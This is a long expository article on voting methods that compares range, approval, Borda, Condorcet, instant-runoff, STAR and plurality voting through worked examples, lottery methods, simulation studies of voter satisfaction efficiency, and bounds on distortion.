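Strategic voting can also increase total utility. Suppose 40 voters have utilities of 10 for X, 7 for Y and 0 for Z, 35 have 10 for Y and 0 for X, and 25 have 10 for Z, 8 for Y and 0 for X. Honest plurality voting elects X with 40 votes. If the Z supporters see that Z can't win and vote for Y, Y wins with 60. Y's total utility is 830, compared with 400 for X. The Z supporters acted for their own advantage, but their votes reflected their preference for Y over X, which honest plurality ballots leave out.

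Lehtinen (2008), in *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, tested this effect in simulated elections with three candidates and 2,001 voters. The voters received imprecise information about each candidate's support, much like a poll, and used it to estimate how likely the various ties were. Under approval voting, they then approved every candidate with a positive expected gain, calculated as in the derivation above. Lehtinen ran 2,000 elections for each set of assumptions and counted how often the utilitarian winner won. Under plurality, this happened significantly more often when voters were strategic. Under approval voting, it happened often whether voters were strategic or simply approved everyone above their average, and more often than under any other method Lehtinen had studied in a similar way. Candidates with broad support tend to gain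 many strategic votes and lose few, while candidates whom many voters dislike gain hardly any.

Lehtinen did not simulate range voting, and the finding about plurality doesn't directly apply to it. When voters have equal stakes, honest range voting always elects the utilitarian winner, so strategic voting can only leave the result unchanged or make it worse. Strategic voting improves plurality because plurality ballots omit so much information about voters' preferences. Strategic voting may therefore narrow range voting's lead over other methods.

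If some voters have more at stake than others, exaggeration could correct a mistaken result. When the 55 care more than about 3.7 times as much as the 45, A is the better winner, and 37 exaggerated ballots would elect A. But caring more about an election doesn't by itself give a voter more reason to exaggerate. Multiplying all her utilities by 5 multiplies every bracket in the derivation by 5, so her best ballot stays the same.

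The finding about approval voting is more relevant, because large electorates of strategic range voters would cast approval ballots. An A supporter in the 55/45 election should often give B the top score too, so the derivation doesn't support Lehtinen's later prediction that strategic voters would give points to only one candidate.

Exaggerated ballots can still reveal strength of preference when voters' opinions vary. If every pair of candidates is equally likely to tie, an A supporter gives B a 10 when B is worth more than 5 to her and a 0 otherwise. If A supporters' utilities for B are spread evenly from 0 to 10, half will give B a 10, so B's average score from them is 5, the same as with honest ballots. But if they all value B at 8, as in the 55/45 election, they will all give B a 10 or all give B a 0, depending on the polls.

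### Methods that reward honesty

By Gibbard's theorem, a voting method can make honesty the best policy for everyone only if chance influences the result. The simplest such method draws one ballot at random and elects that voter's favourite. Another draws two candidates at random and holds a majority vote between them. Gibbard proved in 1977 that every truthful method based on rankings is a mixture of procedures that either consult a single voter or choose between only two candidates.

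A truthful method can also use scores. Draw one voter at random and let *s* be her score for her second choice among three candidates, on a scale from 0 to 1 with her favourite at 1 and her last choice at 0. Elect her favourite with probability (4 − *s*²)/6, her second choice with probability (1 + 2*s*)/6 and her last choice with probability (1 − *s*)²/6. If her true utility for the second choice is *u*, she expects

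(4 − *s*² + *u* + 2*us*)/6,

which is greatest when *s* = *u*. A higher score makes her second choice more likely to win, but at the expense of her favourite as well as her last choice, and the formula balances these effects so that exaggeration in either direction costs her something.

In the 55/45 election the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Expected total utility |
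|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random voter's favourite | 55% | 0% | 45% | 505 |
| Majority vote on a random pair | 67% | 33% | 0% | 648 |
| Score lottery | 31% | 45% | 24% | 658 |
| Range voting, honest | 0% | 100% | 0% | **845** |
| Range voting, 37 A supporters cut B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 550 |

Two of the lotteries do better here than range voting with exaggerated ballots. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen study how such methods perform in their worst-case electorates. They scale every voter's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and compare each method's expected total with the greatest possible total. With three candidates and many voters, both the random favourite and the random pair guarantee about half of that maximum. The best truthful method based on rankings guarantees somewhere between 61.6% and 64.1%. A lottery that uses one randomly chosen voter's scores can guarantee more than 66%, so scores remain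 useful even when nobody can gain by lying. No truthful method of any kind can guarantee 94%.

The guarantees shrink as the number of candidates, *m*, grows. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's general method picks a candidate at random three quarters of the time. Otherwise it draws a random voter and picks at random from roughly the top √*m* candidates on her ballot. This secures at least 0.37/*m*^(3/4) of the maximum. Lee's *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (2013) improves this to a guarantee proportional to 1/*m*^(2/3) by choosing a random voter's favourite half the time and one of her top *m*^(1/3) candidates the other half. With eight times as many candidates, the guarantee then falls to a quarter of its previous value instead of about a fifth. Lee calls the new rate the best possible, but the proof covers only truthful methods that use rankings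 or consult a single random voter. Methods that combine several voters' scores might do better.

Gibbard rejected the random favourite and the random pair for real elections because "they leave too much to chance". The score lottery has the same defect, since it gives C, whom 55 of the 100 voters like least, a nearly one-in-four chance of winning.

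## Simulated elections that measure total satisfaction

Exaggeration raises total utility in some elections and lowers it in others, so a few examples can't show whether strategic voters cancel out range voting's advantage. To find out, researchers have to average total utility over many elections, using the kind of invented voters Lehtinen recommends, whose utilities are known.

### Regret and efficiency

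The standard measure is Bayesian regret. A researcher calculates it in five steps:

1. Create some voters and candidates, and give each voter a utility for each candidate.
2. Have the voters fill in ballots by a fixed rule, which may be honest or strategic.
3. Count the ballots under the voting method.
4. Subtract the winner's total utility from that of the utilitarian winner.
5. Repeat this many times with new voters and candidates, and average the differences.

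A method with a regret of 0 always elects the utilitarian winner. Any other figure depends on the number of voters and the units of utility, which makes regrets from different studies hard to compare. Jameson Quinn, a statistician who wrote a guide to the subject for the Center for Election Science, therefore converts regret into voter satisfaction efficiency, or VSE:

VSE = 1 − (regret of the method) / (regret of a random winner).

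In the 55/45 election, A, B and C have total utilities of 550, 845 and 450, an average of 615. A random winner gives 230 fewer units than B on average. Range voting elects B and scores 100%. Plurality elects A, who gives 295 fewer units than B, so it scores 1 − 295/230, or −28%, which is worse than choosing the winner at random. A simulation averages the regrets over all its elections before dividing them, so one unusual election has little effect.

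Smith traces the idea to Harsanyi's 1955 work and credits Robert Bordley (1983) and Samuel Merrill (1984) with early simulations. *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) adds a 1978 manuscript by Robert Weber. These researchers each compared three to seven methods and generally found that Borda and approval voting did well and plurality did badly. Smith complained that Bordley and Merrill had simulated only honest voters, and that nobody had included range voting.

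### Smith's 144 settings

Smith's 2000 study used electorates of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 200 voters, with two to five candidates and six ways of generating utilities, for 144 combinations. In the simplest, each utility is a separate random number between 0 and 1. In four others, voters and candidates have positions between −1 and +1 on one to four issues. A voter's utility for a candidate is found by multiplying their positions on each issue, adding up the results and adding a random number. The sixth draws utilities from a bell curve, which the issue model approaches as the number of issues grows. Smith ran at least 666,666 elections for each combination, so chance hardly affects the averages.

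He compared about 30 systems, counting the honest and strategic versions of a method separately. The table gives some results for 20 voters, five candidates and random utilities. Honest approval voters approve every candidate whose utility to them is above their average for all the candidates.

| Method | Regret, honest | VSE, honest | Regret, strategic | VSE, strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range voting | 0.049 | 96.7% | 0.316 | 79.0% |
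| Borda | 0.131 | 91.3% | 0.702 | 53.3% |
| Approval | 0.206 | 86.3% | 0.316 | 79.0% |
| Condorcet (least reversal) | 0.222 | 85.2% | 0.863 | 42.6% |
| Instant-runoff | 0.323 | 78.5% | 0.915 | 39.1% |
| Plurality | 0.486 | 67.6% | 0.915 | 39.1% |
| Random winner | 1.502 | 0% | 1.502 | 0% |

A candidate's total utility over 20 such voters averages 10, with a standard deviation of about 1.29. The best of five candidates is typically 1.16 standard deviations above the average, so a random choice gives up about 1.5 units of total utility across the 20 voters.

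Range voting had the lowest regret in all 144 settings, with both honest and strategic voters, though all the serious methods tied when there were only two candidates. Range voting with strategic voters even did better than plurality with honest ones. The results barely changed when utilities depended on issues. With 50 voters, five candidates and two issues, range voting scored 94.7% when voters were honest and 77.0% when they were strategic, while plurality scored 62.3% and 39.2%.

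The gap between honest range voting and honest plurality grows with the number of candidates:

| Candidates | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range voting, honest | 80.5% | 91.5% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Plurality, honest | 80.5% | 76.1% | 71.6% | 67.6% |

With two candidates, range voting with normalised scores and plurality voting both amount to a majority vote, which sometimes lets a majority with a mild preference outvote a minority with more at stake. As more candidates stand, most voters find at least one they like a lot and one they dislike a lot. The gap in utility between best and worst candidate then becomes more similar from voter to voter, so normalising the scores distorts them less. A plurality ballot, however, leaves out more of what the voter thinks as the number of candidates grows.

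The range-voting advocate Shentrup, in *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index*, converted Smith's regrets into the same kind of percentage and concluded that range voting "effectively doubles the benefit brought about by the invention of democracy". The score roughly doubles, from 39% under plurality to 79% under range voting, only when voters are strategic. Plurality with honest voters already scores 68%. The claim also treats a random choice among the candidates on a ballot, which scores 0%, as equivalent to life without democracy. Hereditary rulers and generals aren't chosen at random from electable candidates, so the 0% baseline doesn't measure how well they govern.

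### Voters who misjudge the candidates

The political scientist Steven Brams doubted that range voting would work with poorly informed voters, so Smith reran some of the elections. To simulate ignorance, he added a random error to each voter's utility for each candidate and had the voters act on the result, but he still measured regret by the true utilities. In the more extreme version, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.99, more than three times that of the true utilities.

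| 200 voters, 5 candidates, random utilities | Regret | VSE |
|---|---|---|
| Range voting, honest | 3.49 | 26.5% |
| Borda, honest | 3.55 | 25.2% |
| Condorcet (least reversal), honest | 3.62 | 23.8% |
| Instant-runoff, honest | 3.70 | 22.1% |
| Range voting, strategic | 3.72 | 21.7% |
| Plurality, honest | 3.86 | 18.7% |
| Plurality, strategic | 4.22 | 11.1% |
| Random winner | 4.75 | 0% |

Range voting still comes first, but its lead over honest plurality shrinks from 29 percentage points to 8. Informing voters better would raise total satisfaction far more here than improving the voting method.

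However, this kind of ignorance lowers every method's score by almost the same factor. The voters' mistaken utilities have a correlation of only about 0.28 with the true ones, so even a method that added them up exactly would score about 28%. Honest range voting reaches about 95% of that maximum and honest plurality 67%, almost exactly their scores with well-informed voters.

The damage is so severe partly because of how Smith generated utilities. Candidates in the random model have no qualities that voters in general would like or dislike, so any lead in total utility arises by chance and is no larger than the chance differences that the errors produce. If one candidate were really better for most people, independent errors would mostly cancel in a large electorate and the better candidate would still stand out. Smith didn't simulate errors that many voters share, which would not cancel.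 He did simulate elections in which voters understood some candidates better than others, and range voting again had the lowest regret.

### A standard that suits range voting

Range voting was almost bound to win among honest voters, because regret measures the shortfall in total utility, and honest range voting adds up those same utilities after normalising them. Its shortfall of 3.3% with five candidates therefore comes entirely from the normalising. The LessWrong essay *four levels of voting methods* likewise calls adding scores theoretically optimal once a model gives voters utilities.

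Smith dismisses an older measure, the frequency with which a method elects the Condorcet winner, as "intentionally contrived" to make Condorcet methods look best. A Condorcet supporter could make nearly the same complaint about regret. A utilitarian would reply that an election ought to maximise total utility, but that reply relies on the ethical argument for summing utilities, which the simulation does not strengthen. The results for honest voters are more useful for showing how far the other methods fall short. By the utilitarian standard, Borda loses about 9% of the possible gain over a random winner, and plurality loses about 32%.

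Small choices about utilities can also determine whether a simulation's result is a mistake. Merrill reported that majority vote between two candidates always elected the one with the greater total utility. Smith suspected a bug in Merrill's program, since a majority can prefer the candidate with the lower total. But Merrill's result would be correct if the utilities were normalised, because every voter would then have the same size gap in utility between the two candidates.

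Smith's electorates also suit normalised scores, because strong feelings are as likely on one side as on the other. None of the six ways of generating utilities produces a group like the 40 fishermen. Adding such groups would raise the regret of both honest range voting and majority-based methods, so the order of the methods might not change, but Smith's figures can't show whether it would.

### Frontrunners chosen at random

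The results for strategic voters may be stronger evidence, because the definition of regret doesn't guarantee that exaggerated range ballots will do well. But those results depend on how the simulated voters learn who is likely to win.

Smith always makes candidates 1 and 2 the frontrunners, whatever the voters' utilities are. He justifies this by arguing that his programs treat all candidates alike, so any candidate is equally likely to lead the polls over many elections. That is true before the computer assigns the utilities, but a poll of the voters afterwards would tend to put popular candidates in front.

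Strategic plurality voters all choose between the two frontrunners, so the method becomes a majority vote between two randomly chosen candidates. Smith's study includes that procedure as a separate system, and with 20 voters and five candidates, it and strategic plurality both have a regret of 0.915.

The 39% in the first table follows from this assumption by arithmetic. On average, the better of two random candidates is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean and the best of five is 1.16 above it, so even a perfect choice between two random frontrunners would score only about 48.5%. A majority vote between two candidates achieves 80.5% of what is possible, and 80.5% of 48.5% is 39%.

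If the polls always put the two candidates with the greatest total utility in front, strategic plurality would score about 90% by the same kind of calculation, because a majority usually picks the better of the two and the other is nearly as good. Real polls lie between these extremes. Better polls might also help strategic range voters, so the 40-point lead in Smith's table doesn't show how large the lead would be in an election with informative polls.

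Smith's version is useful for testing whether voters can avoid electing one of two bad frontrunners. Plurality voters who refuse to waste their votes must choose one of the two, but range voters can give the top score to both the frontrunner they prefer and a third candidate, who wins if enough voters do this. This is a real advantage where money or early publicity decides who counts as a serious contender, and approval voting shares it.

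Several ranked methods do as badly as plurality for a related reason. Smith has their strategic voters rank the better frontrunner first and the other one last, with everybody else in honest order between them. More than half the electorate then puts the more popular frontrunner first. That candidate wins every two-way comparison, and so wins under any Condorcet method. Under instant-runoff voting, the two frontrunners collect all the first places and everyone else drops out. Smith proves that, ties aside, plurality, instant-runoff and three Condorcet-type methods all elect the same candidate, and calls this "very damning testimony" against the alternatives to plurality. (The Condorcet figure in the table is slightly better than plurality's because 20 voters often split 10 to 10.)

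The proof is sound, but it assumes that voters would fill in their ballots this way. Under a Condorcet method, a voter whose favourite has a small chance of winning gives up that chance by ranking a frontrunner higher, often for no benefit. Smith admits that nobody knew the best strategy for these methods, and guesses that truly rational voters would be even less honest and do more damage. But in a later simulation of a Condorcet method and instant-runoff voting, Wolk and colleagues found that voters who used a similar strategy, which favours candidates with good chances, did worse for themselves than if they had been honest.

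The order of the methods changes if voters are more honest under some methods than under others. Smith lists this among the possible "escape hatches" from his conclusion. If Condorcet voters rank honestly while range voters exaggerate, the Condorcet method scores 85% and range voting 79%. He thinks this would happen only if voters were deluded about Condorcet strategy. But they could also be honest because exaggeration is hard to plan under a Condorcet method, or because it rarely helps them.

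### Quinn's voters and the case for STAR

Quinn tried to make the simulated electorate more realistic. Random utilities make all candidates about equally good, so elections are unnaturally close. Placing everyone on a few ideological dimensions, with most people near the centre, is also unrealistic, because majority cycles almost never occur. Quinn's preferred model groups issues together and sorts voters into clusters on each group of issues. A voter might belong to a liberal cluster on social questions and an isolationist one on foreign policy. Each cluster has its own typical position, spread and level of concern about those issues.

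He also sorts the simulated elections by type. In almost half, the Condorcet winner would win even under plurality, so any reasonable method does well. In about 9%, the Condorcet winner has too few first preferences to avoid elimination under instant-runoff voting, a pattern known as the centre squeeze. About 2% have a majority cycle at the top. Changing the assumptions about voters mostly changes how common each type is, and has much less effect on how well a method performs within each type. Readers who think centre squeezes occur in fewer than 9% of elections can therefore give the results for that type less weight.

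Equal Vote, which campaigns for STAR voting, reports on its page *Election Accuracy* that STAR outperformed every other method under serious consideration in Quinn's 2017 results. STAR's VSE was over 98% with honest voters and stayed above 91% with many strategic ones. Instant-runoff voting ranged from 80% to 91%, and plurality from 71% to 86%. The page wrongly describes these figures as how often a method elects "the correct winner". A method that always elected a close second-best candidate would have a high VSE without ever electing the best one.

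Plurality's worst score is 71% in Quinn's model and 39% in Smith's table. The two models differ in many ways, but much of the gap probably arises because Quinn's voters learn from polls which candidates are actually popular.

STAR can beat range voting, even though honest range voting comes very close to maximising the sum, because normalised scores hide differences in stakes. Suppose 60 voters score B at 10 and A at 8, 40 voters score A at 10 and B at 5, and everybody gives C a 0. Range voting elects A by 880 to 800. If the election matters twice as much to the 60, the true totals are 1,360 for A and 1,400 for B, and STAR's runoff elects B by 60 votes to 40. In the 55/45 election, the runoff replaces the better candidate with a worse one. Which kind of election is more common depends on the electorate, so the runoff can do better in a model where clusters of voters care to different degrees,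 even if it would not in Smith's original models.

Some of Smith's later simulations also favour a runoff. Equal Vote reports that in a Center for Range Voting chart of about 50 systems, score voting followed by a separate runoff between the top two candidates came first. Instant-runoff voting came 42nd and plurality last.

Simulation results can depend heavily on what counts as an honest ballot, as approval voting shows. Quinn (2017) shared a chart with a discussion group in *Simplified VSE graph*. Shentrup objected that approval voting did well with strategic voters but "WAY worse" with honest ones, and suspected a serious fault in the model. Smith's simulations had shown the reverse, 86% for honest approval voters and 79% for strategic ones. Quinn later acknowledged in his guide to VSE that approving every candidate above one's own average, which he had labelled "ideal", was not ideal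 with the utilities his model produced. Range voting partly avoids this problem because normalising leaves less room to dispute what an honest ballot is.

VSE also accounts only for who wins. Quinn lists what this leaves out: the complexity of the voting method and its effects on campaigns and on who decides to run. He chose the word "satisfaction" because a voter may be pleased with a result but later benefit little from the winner's decisions.

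Wolk and colleagues, including Quinn, developed the model further in 2023. Their main comparison uses 10,000 electorates of 5,001 voters, with six candidates each. Voters judge who can win from a simulated approval poll with an error of about 5 percentage points. STAR and a Condorcet method called Smith/Minimax had the highest VSE. Smith/Minimax elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise compares candidates by their worst head-to-head defeats. The results were broadly similar with three to twelve candidates and with simpler models of the electorate.

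The study compares STAR with plurality, approval and instant-runoff voting, and with two-round versions of plurality and approval. Its results support STAR over these methods, but it doesn't test plain range voting, so it offers no direct evidence that STAR's runoff improves on simply electing the candidate with the highest total score. The article discloses that Sara Wolk is also executive director of the Equal Vote Coalition. Quinn joined the coalition's board in 2020. According to the article, his early work on the model came before any serious campaigning for STAR, and he had hoped the model would favour methods like majority judgment. The code is public, so readers can rerun the simulations. Smith also published his program.

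Wolk and colleagues also measure how much a voter gains from strategy. They take a group that would benefit from changing the result and switch its members to strategic ballots one at a time, starting with whoever has most to gain, until the winner changes. They record the gain to the voter who tipped the result, as a percentage of the gap between that voter's favourite and an average candidate, or zero if the winner never changes. The average gain from the most rewarding strategy was 14% under plurality, 10% under approval voting, 3% under instant-runoff voting and 2% under STAR. Under Smith/Minimax, every strategy they tried hurt its users more than it helped them.

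The approval figure is the closest available guide to range voting, because strategic range ballots in a large election are approval ballots. Quinn's 2017 results included range voting directly. Equal Vote reports that in those results, strategy succeeded about three times as often as it backfired under range voting, 2.7 times as often under instant-runoff voting and 17 times as often under plurality. Under STAR, it succeeded about as often as it backfired. By this measure, range voting encourages strategy only slightly more than instant-runoff voting, whose supporters often present resistance to strategy as its main strength.

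### Elections built from opinion surveys

Green-Armytage and colleagues used real opinions instead of invented ones. Their largest source was the Politbarometer, a regular German survey in which people rate politicians on a numerical scale. Following the procedure in Green-Armytage's earlier study of strategy, they built 126,637 three-candidate elections from 610 surveys between 1977 and 2008. They then compared 54 voting rules on efficiency and resistance. Efficiency is the share of elections in which honest ballots elect the utilitarian winner, so picking winners at random would score about 33% rather than 0%. Resistance is the share in which no group of voters could gain by changing its ballots.

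| Rule | Efficiency | Resistance to strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Range voting, survey ratings as given | 100% | 18% |
| Range voting, normalised | 95.5% | 70% |
| Borda | 95.4% | 62% |
| Approval | 95.4% | 72% |
| Condorcet winner, otherwise normalised range | 95.2% | 81% |
| Condorcet winner, otherwise instant-runoff | 95.2% | 98% |
| Instant-runoff | 94.5% | 98% |
| Plurality | 90.3% | 77% |
| Random voter's favourite | 51.8% | 100% |

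The 100% in the first row is true by definition, because the ratings serve as both ballots and utilities. The fair comparison is the second row, where range voting leads instant-runoff voting by one percentage point. In Smith's three-candidate elections with 20 voters and random utilities, the lead was 11 points of VSE, though the measures aren't quite the same. Efficiency doesn't measure how bad a wrong winner is, but the authors also calculated the winner's total as a share of the best possible total and found little difference.

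A more likely explanation is that real politicians differ in popularity. When one candidate is clearly better liked than the others, most methods elect that candidate. The efficiency scores of the 54 rules in the survey results have a correlation of 0.99 with those from an eight-dimensional model of political opinion, and 0.84 with those from completely random utilities. Green-Armytage and colleagues consider random utilities unrealistic because, in a large electorate, they give every candidate almost the same share of the vote.

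Their figures may still understate how well normalised range voting does. The researchers don't know whether ratings are comparable between respondents. If some people keep to the middle of the scale only out of habit, normalising their ratings removes an error, and range voting chose the right winner in some of the 4.5% of elections it supposedly got wrong.

The authors recommend electing the Condorcet winner if one exists and using instant-runoff voting otherwise. Switching from this rule to normalised range voting raises efficiency by about a third of a percentage point and lowers resistance to strategic voting by 28 points. They would choose range voting where people can count on each other to vote honestly, as when close friends pick a restaurant. They also prove that adding a Condorcet step to range voting never makes an election vulnerable to strategy if it wasn't already. In the German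 data, this step lowers efficiency by about a quarter of a point and raises resistance by 11 points.

A utilitarian needn't weigh efficiency against resistance this way, because the resistance score counts harmless and disastrous opportunities for strategic voting equally. But range voting's lead in efficiency is small. If exaggeration made it miss the utilitarian winner in one or two more elections out of a hundred, while instant-runoff voters stayed honest, instant-runoff voting would be more efficient.

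### Simulations from 2025 and 2026

Recent simulations mostly use standards other than total utility. *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* (Zhang, Killewald and colleagues, 2025) simulated more than half a million US Senate elections with data from the American National Election Studies. It measured how centrist and representative the winners were, whether a majority preferred them, and how well each rule resisted spoilers. Condorcet methods did clearly better than the other rules and differed little among themselves, while plurality and instant-runoff voting came last on every measure. A Condorcet method is almost bound to do well at electing candidates whom majorities prefer, much as range voting is almost bound to do well at maximising utility. The paper leaves strategic voting to later work.

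*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) uses another American survey, the Cooperative Election Study, to compare how well voting methods elect moderates. Condorcet methods do better than instant-runoff voting, but their advantage is much smaller once the model includes more factors. Some other ranked methods elect more moderate winners than either.

*Electoral Systems Simulator* (Mukherjee, 2026) includes range voting and uses a standard closer to the utilitarian one. Voters and candidates have positions on a two-dimensional map, and a good winner is close to the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all voters. If utility falls in proportion to distance, a candidate at that point would give voters the greatest possible total utility. With honest voters, range voting, Borda and a Condorcet method elected winners equally close to the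 median in three of the scenarios, including one with a single broad consensus and one with a dominant party. In a polarised electorate, plurality and instant-runoff voting both elected a candidate from the larger camp, about eight times as far from the median as the winner under the best standard method. Approval voting also failed there, although its result depends on how far a candidate can be from a voter's favourite and still get that voter's approval.

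The interactive simulator *A Satisficing Voter Model* also measures VSE, but its voters may be unsure of their own utilities and may tire before they finish the ballot, two weaknesses that most earlier models ignored. Its author warns that the results for strategic voting need checking, because range voting, approval, STAR and the Condorcet method all look nearly perfect in ideal conditions, which could be due to a bug.

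The model of tired voters is more informative. Each voter considers only some of the candidates, starting with their favorites, and gives the rest a 0. If someone who would approve three of six candidates considers only those three, their approval ballot stays the same, but their range ballot no longer distinguishes among the other three. In Smith's simulations, honest range voting did better as more candidates stood, but his voters scored every candidate.

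## How close rankings come to the utilitarian winner

In the German surveys, the Borda count found the utilitarian winner almost exactly as often as normalised range voting, even though its ballots record only the order in which voters rank the candidates. This is possible because a candidate's place in a voter's ranking is evidence of that candidate's utility to the voter. Anyone who knows how utilities are typically spread can estimate how much more a first choice is worth than a second.

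### What a rank is worth

Suppose each voter's utilities for three candidates are independent random numbers, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The three numbers divide the line from 0 to 1 into four intervals of equal average length. We can see why by placing four points at random on a circle with a circumference of 1. By symmetry, the four gaps have the same average length. Cutting the circle at one of the points turns it into the line, with the other three points on it. Each interval therefore averages 1/4, so a voter's last choice is worth 1/4 on average, her second choice 1/2 and her first choice 3/4.

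An official who sees only rankings can add up these averages. A candidate with *f* first places, *s* second places and *l* last places has an expected total of ¾*f* + ½*s* + ¼*l*. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 1 for each voter gives 2*f* + *s*, the candidate's Borda count.

Robert Weber reached a version of this result in unpublished work from 1978. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues write in *Optimal Social Choice Functions* that Weber considered little beyond scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking, and showed that Borda becomes the best of them as the electorate grows. They prove the stronger result that, with these utilities, Borda gives a higher expected total than any other method based on rankings, including Condorcet methods and instant-runoff voting, for any number of voters.

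Their general theorem covers any utility distribution that is symmetric across candidates, provided voters' utilities are independent of one another. The best method then gives each place points equal to the average utility of a candidate ranked there, because a candidate's expected total utility is a sum with one term for each voter, and each term depends only on where that voter ranked the candidate.

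In the 55/45 election, the uniform averages give A an expected total of 52.5, B 50 and C 47.5. A is therefore the best guess from the rankings, but B has the highest actual total. The guess is wrong because these voters all rate B near the top, whereas a second choice is usually about halfway between the first and the last.

### Other distributions, other points

The number of points each rank should receive depends on how voters' utilities are distributed. If voters find most candidates mediocre and an occasional one excellent, utilities might follow an exponential distribution. With three candidates, a second place is then worth a third as much as a first, counting a last place as zero. If voters instead like most candidates and detest an occasional one, the mirror image of that distribution makes a second place worth two thirds as much as a first. Using two thirds, the totals in the 55/45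 election are A 55, B 67 and C 45, so B wins.

So rankings can elect a compromise candidate if the counting rule treats second choices as good. But the same rule would elect B in the version of this election where everyone thinks poorly of B.

Boutilier and colleagues suggest learning the points for each rank from a sample of electorates whose utilities are known. Finding the exact best points for a sample is computationally hard, but their program solves the problem in practice. In tests on a random model and a real data set, the learned points lost very little utility on average, and so did Borda.

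In a large electorate, Weber's random utilities, like those in the simulations, make all the candidates about equally good. Pivato's *Statistical utilitarianism* avoids this by allowing any collection of rankings. For each voter, the model draws utilities from a common distribution and assigns the largest to her first choice, the next largest to her second, and so on. It then multiplies them by an unknown conversion factor that averages 1, as in Pivato's theorem about imprecise comparisons. If each place on the ballot is worth points equal to its expected utility, the chance that the winner's average utility falls noticeably short of the highest possible shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

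With three candidates, Borda's points are best for any symmetric distribution of utilities. With more candidates, they may need adjusting. For seven candidates and utilities that follow a bell curve, the best points for the top four places are 1, 0.56, 0.26 and 0, whereas Borda's, on the same scale, are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The middle places are closer together because a bell curve bunches utilities in the middle. According to Armstrong and Mattei's *Optimal Voting* (2026), Pivato's *Asymptotic utilitarianism in scoring rules* (2016) shows that Borda is highly likely to elect the utilitarian winner under a variety of distributions.

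These theorems require strength of preference to be unrelated to the order of preference. The harbour election violates this condition because the fishermen share both a ranking and a reason to care about the result. Pivato also describes polarised electorates for which no fixed set of points for each rank would work well. If one voter thinks six of ten candidates are good enough and another thinks only one is, the first approves of their third choice and the second rejects theirs. Pivato proves that approval voting comes close to the utilitarian optimum in such electorates when they are large.

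### Points for other measures of welfare

Someone who gives priority to the badly off can also use rankings, but with different points. Armstrong and Mattei judge a winner by a power mean of the voters' utilities:

((*u*₁^*p* + *u*₂^*p* + … + *uₙ*^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

At *p* = 1, the formula is the ordinary average that utilitarians use. As *p* falls, low utilities count for more. At *p* = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, known as Nash welfare, and as *p* approaches minus infinity only the worst-off voter counts.

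Armstrong and Mattei prove that for every finite *p*, some scoring rule is the best method based on rankings in a large electorate. They assume that voters' utilities are positive and independent of one another, and that the distribution is symmetric across candidates. Each place earns the expected value of (*u*^*p* − 1)/*p*, or of log *u* for Nash welfare. In Weber's setting with three candidates, the logarithms average −1/3, −5/6 and −11/6, so for Nash welfare, with last place set to zero, a second place is worth two thirds of a first. This rule elects B in the 55/45 election. When only the worst-off voter counts, the best rule in a large electorate gives a point for every place except last, and B wins again, with 100 points to A's 55.

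They also ran simulations with 100 voters and 20 candidates, measuring welfare on the same kind of scale as VSE. The best points had a similar shape under several different utility distributions, but no standard rule came close to the best points in every setting. They then dropped the assumption that voters are independent and placed voters and candidates at random in a space where utility falls with distance. A computer search over 20,000 simulated elections found points with shapes that the theory doesn't predict. But when the positions filled a cube, Borda did almost as well as the best points the search found, for every measure of welfare they tried.

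None of these experiments includes range voting, so they show how well different points work, but not how much scores would add.

### The worst that rankings can hide

A method with a good average can still fail badly in particular elections. Suppose an official knows the rankings in the 55/45 election and that every voter's utilities run from 0 for the last choice to 10 for the first. A's total must be 550 and C's 450. B is second on every ballot, so B's total could be anything from 0 to 1,000.

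Electing A might give the voters only 55% of the best possible total, and electing B might give them nothing. A lottery that elects A with a probability of 69% and B with a probability of 31% guarantees an expected total of at least 69% of the best possible, whatever B is worth. No other method based only on these rankings can guarantee more.

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion as a measure of this danger in 2006. A method's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best candidate's total utility to the winner's, over all utilities that fit the rankings. For a lottery, the winner's expected total utility is used. In the example, electing A has a distortion of 1.82, and the best lottery has a distortion of 1.45.

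Boutilier and colleagues normalise differently, by assuming that each voter's utilities are at least zero and add up to 1. An assumption like this is necessary because otherwise one voter could have so much at stake that her favourite would always be the right winner. A voter who likes only one candidate can then give that candidate a utility of 1, while a voter who is indifferent between *m* candidates gives each of them 1/*m*.

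Plurality can do very badly by this standard. Suppose 1,000 voters divide their first places equally among ten candidates and X wins on a tie-break. If X's 100 supporters are nearly indifferent between all ten, X is worth about 0.1 to each of them, a total of 10. X may be worth nothing to the other 900. Meanwhile, B could be worth 1 to each of B's 100 supporters, 0.5 to each of the 800 who rank neither B nor X first, and 0.1 to each of X's supporters. B's total would then be 510, which is 51 times X's. With ten candidates, this ratio can never exceed 100, because the plurality winner always has at least a tenth of the first places, each worth at least 0.1.

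Other methods that don't use chance have a similar problem. Suppose every voter ranks B second, and the other nine candidates split the first places equally. If the method elects B, the winner might be worth nothing to anyone, but if it elects one of the other nine, B might be worth 41 times as much as the winner.

| Method | Distortion with *m* candidates | 10 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
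| Plurality | from *m*²/2 + 1 to *m*² | 51 to 100 | 5,001 to 10,000 |
| Any method without chance | at least *m*(*m* − 2)/2 + 1 | at least 41 | at least 4,901 |
| Harmonic lottery | at most 2√(*m*(ln *m* + 1)) | at most 11.5 | at most 47 |
| Any lottery | at least √*m*/3 | at least 1.1 | at least 3.3 |

The two bounds for lotteries come from Boutilier and colleagues. Their harmonic lottery picks a candidate at random half the time. The rest of the time, each candidate's chance is proportional to its points, with 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second, 1/3 for each third, and so on. These points are the highest utilities that the rankings allow. A voter's third choice can't be worth more than 1/3 to her, because two other candidates are worth at least as much and her utilities add up to 1. A more complicated lottery has a distortion only slightly above the order of √*m*, which is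 close to the best possible.

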